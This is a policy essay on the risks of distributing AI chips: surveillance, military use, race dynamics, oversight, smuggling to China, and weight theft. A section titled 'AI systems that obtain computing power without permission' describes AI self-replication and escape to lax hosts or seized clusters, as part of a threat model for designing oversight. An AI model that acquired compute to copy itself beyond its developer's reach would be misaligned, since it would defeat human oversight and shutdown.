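Some researchers doubt that computing power is what limits such systems. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that an AI system is distinguished by the data it learns from, and that chips and software are ordinary by comparison. They write mainly about military intelligence, but the point applies at least as well to domestic surveillance, where chips are of little use without personal data. Data that companies collect for advertising can help identify and track people, and a government can also order telephone companies to hand over records.

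A shipment of AI chips can matter more to a government than to a criminal. A government that rented chips abroad for surveillance would have to send its population's private messages to a foreign company, which could refuse the work or reveal it. Chips at home avoid that problem, so a government with plenty of data and almost no AI chips could do much more surveillance after receiving a few hundred.

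It would be hard to prevent this by limiting how many chips a country can get. A country with enough chips for its universities and hospitals also has the 90 chips in the calculation above. Chip controls could limit the use of the largest models on everybody's messages, but not methods that need less computing power, such as keyword filters that pass only suspicious messages to a model. A supplier that wants to prevent surveillance has to consider the customer and the intended use as well as the number of chips.

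### Hostile militaries

Military uses of AI range from systems that need few chips to projects that need tens of thousands. Khlaaf and colleagues discuss Gospel and Lavender, two systems the Israeli military used to select targets in Gaza. Neither is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model trained on broad data). The researchers argue that models built for a single military task are often more effective at it than foundation models. For such systems, good intelligence data is scarcer than chips.

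Large cyber campaigns require more chips. AISI estimates that an agent would use billions of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a week. A military might run thousands of agents against many targets at once. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure. A state might also train its own frontier model for military research, which would take 50,000 H100s or more. At this scale, chips are the scarce input, because the supply chain runs through a handful of companies and money alone cannot quickly replace it.

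A military also has worse alternatives to owning chips, because it cannot count on a foreign AI company or cloud provider during a war and may not want either to see its work in peacetime. Civilian chips in its own country are more dependable because the government can take them over. A shipment to a commercial buyer in a hostile state can therefore add to that state's military capacity even if the buyer is honest.

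The effect of additional chips on a state's computing power depends on how many it already has. China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, going by Epoch AI's estimates of its share and the world total, so another thousand would increase its computing power by about 0.05%. The same thousand could multiply the capacity of a state that has only a few hundred. Most countries that would gain from wider distribution are not hostile to the suppliers, and shipments to them help a hostile military only if someone transfers the chips to that military or lets it use them remotely.

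### The comparison with enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They note that both are difficult to make, and that more computing power produces a more capable model, just as more fissile material allows a larger explosion. As evidence of the link between computing power and capability, they cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Like Sastry and colleagues, they also point out that chips are easier to track than data or algorithms.

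Under the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and owners would have to prove they had destroyed obsolete chips. Hendrycks and colleagues credit similar controls with helping make nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare. They also expect rivals to see a shared interest, as the United States and Russia did when they secured former Soviet weapons material in the 1990s.

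The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest on quantity. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, which is set by physics and changes little. But a small group of chips can still run a model, only more slowly or for fewer users, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips needed for training.

Critics can also point out that chips have many civilian uses. Uranium does too, but inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched it. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Chips have no equivalent measure, since the same H100 can help design a medicine or a cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that licensing would let legitimate trade continue, and that buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Such controls would not amount to a ban, but judging a buyer's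 intentions would still be difficult, and far more buyers want chips than enriched uranium.

Model weights create another difficulty because, unlike uranium, they cost almost nothing to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and treat protecting weights as a separate defence, alongside controls on chips and safeguards in the models. A copied model still needs chips to run. This approach is reasonable for closed models. Once a developer has released the weights, however, only the limit on chips remains, and it restricts how many copies people can run more than whether they can run one at all.

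The remaining harms require only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international system in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would check how people use the chip. They expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing power outside the system, but argue that it could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of serious danger. This argument is convincing for models that only a large cluster can train and whose weights stay secret, but it fails when a developer openly releases a dangerous model, because a group with sixteen rented chips can then use it.

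## Does it make dangerous AI development harder to oversee?

A developer can cause serious harm without meaning to, because its model may pursue goals that nobody gave it or fail in a way that testing missed. Oversight means that someone outside the company can find out what the developer is building, check its safety work and stop a dangerous training run or release.

Spreading chips widely could weaken oversight, although concentrating them among a few owners also has dangers. More developers could compete to build the most advanced AI, and each would have a reason to cut safety work to keep up. States with weak rules could also find it easier to attract developers, and inspectors would have more sites to find and monitor.

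### Competition between developers

The case that competition makes AI less safe rests mainly on mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

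A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest when μ is 1, and a fifth as much when μ is 5.

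In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when:

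*s* = μ / (*en*)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
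|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra competitors usually increase the danger, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once μ, which measures how much skill matters, exceeds about 3.8.

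The model does not represent chips, and it draws every team's capability from the same range. A real newcomer with a few hundred H100s would have no chance against developers with 50,000 or more, so it would not count as an extra team in the model's sense.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes resources in its model of the race. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. The effect of giving each firm more resources depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can use the extra resources to work on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number, extra resources increase the risk. Firms in such a crowded race keep going even if they expect the outcome to be bad on average, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

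Another model of the race, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), assumes that three competing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It estimates that they would take 69 months under a common limit on research. The 18 months and the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed both come from a published scenario, and Gan calls the results illustrative. In the model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, unless all of them publish their findings immediately. In that case none can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Actual open-weight releases don't meet this condition, because they come late and developers keep some research private.

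The danger also depends on how far a newcomer is behind the leader and how hostile the two are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a new technology. Each can use it at once or wait until it understands it better, and a more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. If the two are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard holds back, and the shared risk rises when it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on a risky version, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. On this reasoning, chips add the most danger when they bring a hostile country close to the leader but not level with it, and little when they go to a friendly country far from the frontier.

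A little experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a study in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices partly reflected their appetite for risk, but also their early habits, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, which have far more to lose and many people who can overrule a bad decision.

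Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also slow deployment, because a firm may delay its entry to learn from its rivals' experiments. However, they find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. Newcomers who use the same chips and build on the same open-weight models would have similar technologies.

### Cheaper computing power

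Distribution could affect safety through price as well as through the number of developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* are constants, and "safety" means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how much each kind of work benefits from computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 but falls by 29% if θ is 2. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes a disaster more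 likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Nobody knows θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues find that if θ is high, helping a weaker developer catch up is harmful, because two evenly matched developers both neglect safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer has the opposite effect, because that developer can win the race and still be careful. That result supports concentrating chips, but the model leaves out any harm from the power the winner would have over everyone else.

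### States with weak rules

Jensen and colleagues point out that a government may regulate too little because it wants its own developers to beat foreign ones. It may also do so to attract data centres. Lax rules are of little use to a frontier developer if the country has no chips, but once the country has a large cluster, a developer can rent it remotely, without moving staff.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer training a model abroad to escape safety rules, perhaps because few countries have strict ones. The nearest example is ByteDance's reported use of about 36,000 GPUs in Malaysia, but the obstacle at home was a chip shortage caused by export controls rather than safety rules.

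Stricter rules would increase the temptation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped frontier development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. More chips in third countries would shorten that time.

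Governments can limit the problem by regulating companies and products as well as places. American law, for example, applies to the data centres that American companies run abroad, and the EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU even if they were trained elsewhere. Neither approach covers a foreign developer that trains a model in a country with lax rules and uses it only there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes closing that gap by letting a country import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its rules.

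### More sites to find and monitor

Belfield argues that governments can oversee frontier AI because they need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. Many of its steps have one to three companies, while each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the argument.

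Developers can reach an agreement more easily when there are few of them, but the agreement may not be strict. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

The next table shows how many sites of each size it would take to hold a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each kind of site would be to find.

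| H100-equivalents per site | Number of sites | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 100 | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 100 | 10,000 | Difficult below about this size |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A thousand sites would also be far more work to inspect if they had separate owners, under dozens of governments, than if one cloud company ran them all and an inspector could begin with its records.

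Even small sites may pose a risk, because developers can link them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Developers have little reason to do this now, since one big cluster is more efficient, but a treaty banning large runs would give them one. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. They add that concentrating chips, for example through export controls, means fewer governments have to cooperate. Functions built into the chips might eventually allow some of this monitoring to be done remotely.

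### AI systems that obtain computing power without permission

Overseeing a developer is of limited use if its AI system can run somewhere else. A system acting without authorisation might obtain chips to run a copy of itself beyond its developer's reach, or to run many copies at once. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success in simplified tests of the skills needed for self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but AISI thought those models were unlikely to self-replicate in real conditions. Models have improved since, so this assessment may be out of date.

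Each copy of a trillion-weight model needs 16 H100s, so even a small host could run one, perhaps without noticing. More hosts with weak customer checks would give such a system more places to run, and stopping it would mean finding every copy and persuading every operator to switch it off. If the operators were in several countries, this could take long enough for new copies to appear elsewhere. A register of chips, with somebody responsible for each cluster, would make the search faster.

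However, chips are already easy to rent, so another shipment changes this risk only slightly unless it goes to unusually lax hosts. Large clusters pose a further danger because an AI system that took control of a site with 100,000 H100s could run more than 6,000 copies of a trillion-weight model there. A big operator is more likely than a small one to notice the intrusion, but missing it would be much more serious.

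### The strictest proposal

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would put almost all AI chips under international monitoring. They work at MIRI, and their aim is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. The main limits are:

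| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires prior approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

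Each member country would have 120 days to find all its clusters above the limit, register them and bring them into declared facilities. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor use continuously and track new chips from the factory. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. The agreement would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable.

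The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. If the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the banned amount. That amount is very low by current standards. DeepSeek used almost four times as much for V3.2-Exp, and xAI used about 500 times as much for Grok 4.

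Without the ban on research, the 16-chip limit would soon be too high. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to fewer than two chips within two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of a 10-fold fall each year, it would have to drop below one chip over the same period, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

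The proposal depends on large assumptions: that superintelligence could kill everyone, that current safety research won't prevent this in time, and that frontier AI will continue to require thousands of specialised chips. It also requires that governments can find small clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to be hard, and that the open-weight models people could still run on 16 unmonitored chips are acceptably safe. If such models become dangerous to run, governments would need much more intrusive controls. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

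### The dangers of concentration

Whoever controls most of the chips, at present mostly a handful of American companies, can decide who else may build advanced AI and on what terms. A country that rents all its computing power can lose access because of a company's commercial decision or a foreign government's order. It also has little influence over the design of the models that its schools, courts and hospitals come to rely on.

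Scher and colleagues share part of this worry. They expect that on the present course between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence, and they give this as a reason to halt its development. But their proposal would give two governments a veto over AI training everywhere, with powers to monitor researchers and shut down data centres. They concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. These safeguards seem unlikely to restrain the two governments that would hold the vetoes.

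Concentration also creates single points of failure. An outage at one cloud company, or a hidden flaw in one widely used model, can affect thousands of organisations at once. A successful attack on one data centre could expose the weights of several leading models. Spreading chips among independent operators limits the damage from any one failure, as long as the operators don't all run the same software and models.

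A third drawback is that fewer people can check AI. If only a few companies can run and modify large models, outsiders have to take their safety claims largely on trust, and a regulator may have to rent computing power from the companies it is investigating. Universities and public institutes with their own chips can test open-weight models, repeat published experiments and look for faults that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. To test closed models, they also need the developer's permission.

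A new developer can make a race safer if it has different aims. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because it would offer a safer route to advanced AI and private competitors would become more careful in response.

### Small clusters and frontier clusters

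These arguments apply to very different numbers of chips. A university with 300 H100s can run and fine-tune a trillion-weight model, which is enough for a great deal of safety research. It could not compete with a developer that uses 160,000 chips for one training run, so the race models give almost no reason to deny it those chips. They do give a reason for caution about new clusters of tens of thousands of chips, especially if the clusters would go to a hostile state near the frontier or a state with weak rules.

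The objection about political and economic power also concerns large clusters. Small grants of chips to universities would let more people check AI, but they would not reduce the leading companies' control of frontier models. Reducing that control would take clusters big enough to train or serve rival models, which are the clusters most likely to intensify a race.

The draft agreement, by contrast, would also cover the university. About 325 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach the agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP ban in 90 days. The main argument for covering clusters this small is algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, then in about three years the university's 300 chips could train a model like today's best, though the leaders would be far ahead by then. Whether the university needs monitoring therefore depends on how dangerous today's frontier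 models would be if many more groups could build them.

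## What can go wrong after chips are installed abroad?

A supplier that approves an export can judge the buyer, the country and the planned use only as they are at the time of sale, but the chips work for years afterward. The owner can later resell them or rent them to a customer the supplier would have refused. Thieves can copy the AI models stored in the data center, the host government can seize the facility, and a hostile military can destroy it.

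### Diversion to China

Most of the evidence on diversion concerns China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 530,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. It started with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000, then lowered the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. For every 100,000 known chips, the true total would be 125,000 if they detect 80% of smuggling, but a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's median assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

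The other estimate starts with the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's overall median of 660,000 is an average of the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

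Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

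| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on the CNAS method. Two of the documented cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, and both rest on allegations. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted no chips.

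Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro case. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods.

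Investigators who count only what they can document find far less. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a report by C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government. C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, about 0.5% of the value in the Super Micro case. It counted a sale only if the records named the chip. It also found purchases by Chinese research institutions and by shell companies whose real owners are hard to identify.

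### The prosecutions

The Super Micro case is the largest. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to The Standard's *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. The only shipments to China that the prosecutors specify were worth $510 million and took place in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

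The firmest evidence comes from a smaller case, in which the Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that they used false shipping records to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. More than $50 million from China funded the operation. According to Epoch AI, the plea agreement indicates that 1,776 of the chips reached China.

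Singapore also arrested two of its own citizens and a Chinese national over alleged fraud in the supply of Dell and Super Micro servers, the Ukrainian news site BIN.ua reported. The authorities suspected that the servers had gone on from Malaysia, their declared destination, to another country.

These cases show that diversion happens on a large scale, but they are not reliable evidence of who does most of it. Large schemes attract more attention from prosecutors and journalists, and one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Many small sellers together might move as many chips as one large company without appearing in an indictment.

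### Renting chips from abroad

Renting chips is easier than smuggling them and has usually been legal. The paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, explains that BIS has said since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that BIS could still have restricted renting by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not. A rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts some of the largest arrangements.

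The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Russian technology site ServerNews, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, gives the quantities behind these shares:

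| H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Chips in China | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

The institute's total combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. The second row of the table excludes the rented capacity. On these figures, renting would provide about 43% of the increase in 2027. An error in any of the four parts would change that share, and the institute uses the estimate to argue for tighter controls.

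The compute that China rents is especially hard to measure because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could rent.

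The lower limit, 670,000, is the total from deals that journalists have reported. King considers it much closer to the truth than the upper limit, and the Institute for Progress figure is only somewhat above the lower limit. A separate ChinaTalk simulation also produced an estimate of about 1 million.

Estimates of how much renting adds to China's computing power differ more than these counts do. IAPS says the reported minimum could raise it by at least 60% in 2026. If that minimum is King's 670,000, China would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has more than three times as many, so by its figures a million rented chips add only 28%.

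A million H100-equivalents is a large amount for developers who cannot legally buy the best chips. The chips could complete six training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days if they were in big enough clusters. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300. The United States bars the export of these chips to China, but even if the claim is right, the companies might have rented the chips legally.

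The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the American government may have deliberately left renting unregulated. Cloud companies can observe what their Chinese customers do, they earn money that would otherwise go to foreign competitors, and Washington can threaten to cut off access later. The first advantage depends on someone collecting the information. King knows of no provider that reports its Chinese rentals to the government, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot know how China uses this computing power unless providers check their customers' identities. The threat to cut off access is more credible because the operator keeps the chips.

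### The Megaspeed case

It can be hard to tell from outside a data centre whether a company is renting its chips to Chinese customers or sending them to China. This is the main uncertainty about Megaspeed, which was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), it took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to a company in the British Virgin Islands. Its assets grew about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to $294 million in 2024.

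In 2024, American authorities opened an inquiry into possible export violations. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore had separately begun investigating in February 2025 whether several companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators wanted to know whether they had then gone on to another destination.

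On 24 June 2025, BIS officials carried out a check at Megaspeed with the company's agreement. Alice Huang, then its chief executive, was present. Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* reports that Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed that day, four months into its own investigation. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport. She left the company in August.

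Trade records suggest that many chips are unaccounted for. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia's controls still need explaining*, a Business Times opinion article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites had found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had located more equipment in other warehouses, but did not say how many of the missing 50,000 GPUs this covered.

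Megaspeed also kept receiving chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Malaysian records show it imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Server makers and distributors often handle Nvidia's chips before they reach a data centre, so a manufacturer's refusal to sell may not stop deliveries.

In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six people.

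Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of relationships with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. American officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, but the Attorney General said that his department had reached no conclusion, and China rejected the allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026).

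Later that day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That standard is much lower than proof that a company has broken the law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

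Restricted chips have turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company, one of Megaspeed's service providers, used a GB300 rack there as security for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a Taiwanese manufacturer. The rack weighs more than 1,500 kg, and Jensen Huang once said such racks were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack, and nobody has publicly explained how it reached Shanghai.

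Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In December 2026, he would not repeat this to members of Congress, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He told a Senate committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to "get to the bottom of this" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). Nvidia could have followed its procedures and still failed to detect a customer determined to deceive it.

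### Theft of model weights

A thief who steals an AI model's weights can copy them without limit, whereas a smuggler can move only the chips he obtains. This risk arises when a developer sends a closed model to a foreign data centre, for example to give local users faster answers or to satisfy a government that wants its citizens' data to stay in the country. A data centre that runs only open-weight models has no secret weights to steal.

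RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should protect against a more capable attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
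| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The upper levels are harder to reach in a data centre abroad, because the host state's intelligence service can recruit the staff, enter the building and intercept equipment on its way there. Another country's service would have to spend much of its budget to get the same access.

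Limits on outgoing data can slow a theft. A thief could copy the 1,000 GB of a trillion-weight model in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the system let out only one megabyte per second, the copy would take nearly 12 days, long enough for someone to notice. But these limits don't stop an insider with physical access to the storage from carrying out the whole model on a pocket-sized disk.

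Insiders have already stolen AI secrets. The Cipher Brief reports that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's chips and data-centre software to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese companies. Another employee scanned Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Ding took designs rather than model weights. He stole them in the United States, so keeping chips at home does not remove the danger from insiders.

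A server can partly protect model weights from a dishonest host by keeping them encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside a protected part of the processor. But *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A government that controls the building could do the same with much better equipment.

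RAND recommends keeping weights on as few systems as possible, which conflicts directly with serving a model from many countries. If each site has an independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* sites loses them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each site has a 1% chance of having a model stolen, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with ten sites and 63% with a hundred. Real sites aren't independent, since they often run the same software, and thieves will look for the weakest one. The calculation also doesn't apply to a developer that keeps its best model at home and sends older ones abroad.

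### Seizure and legal orders

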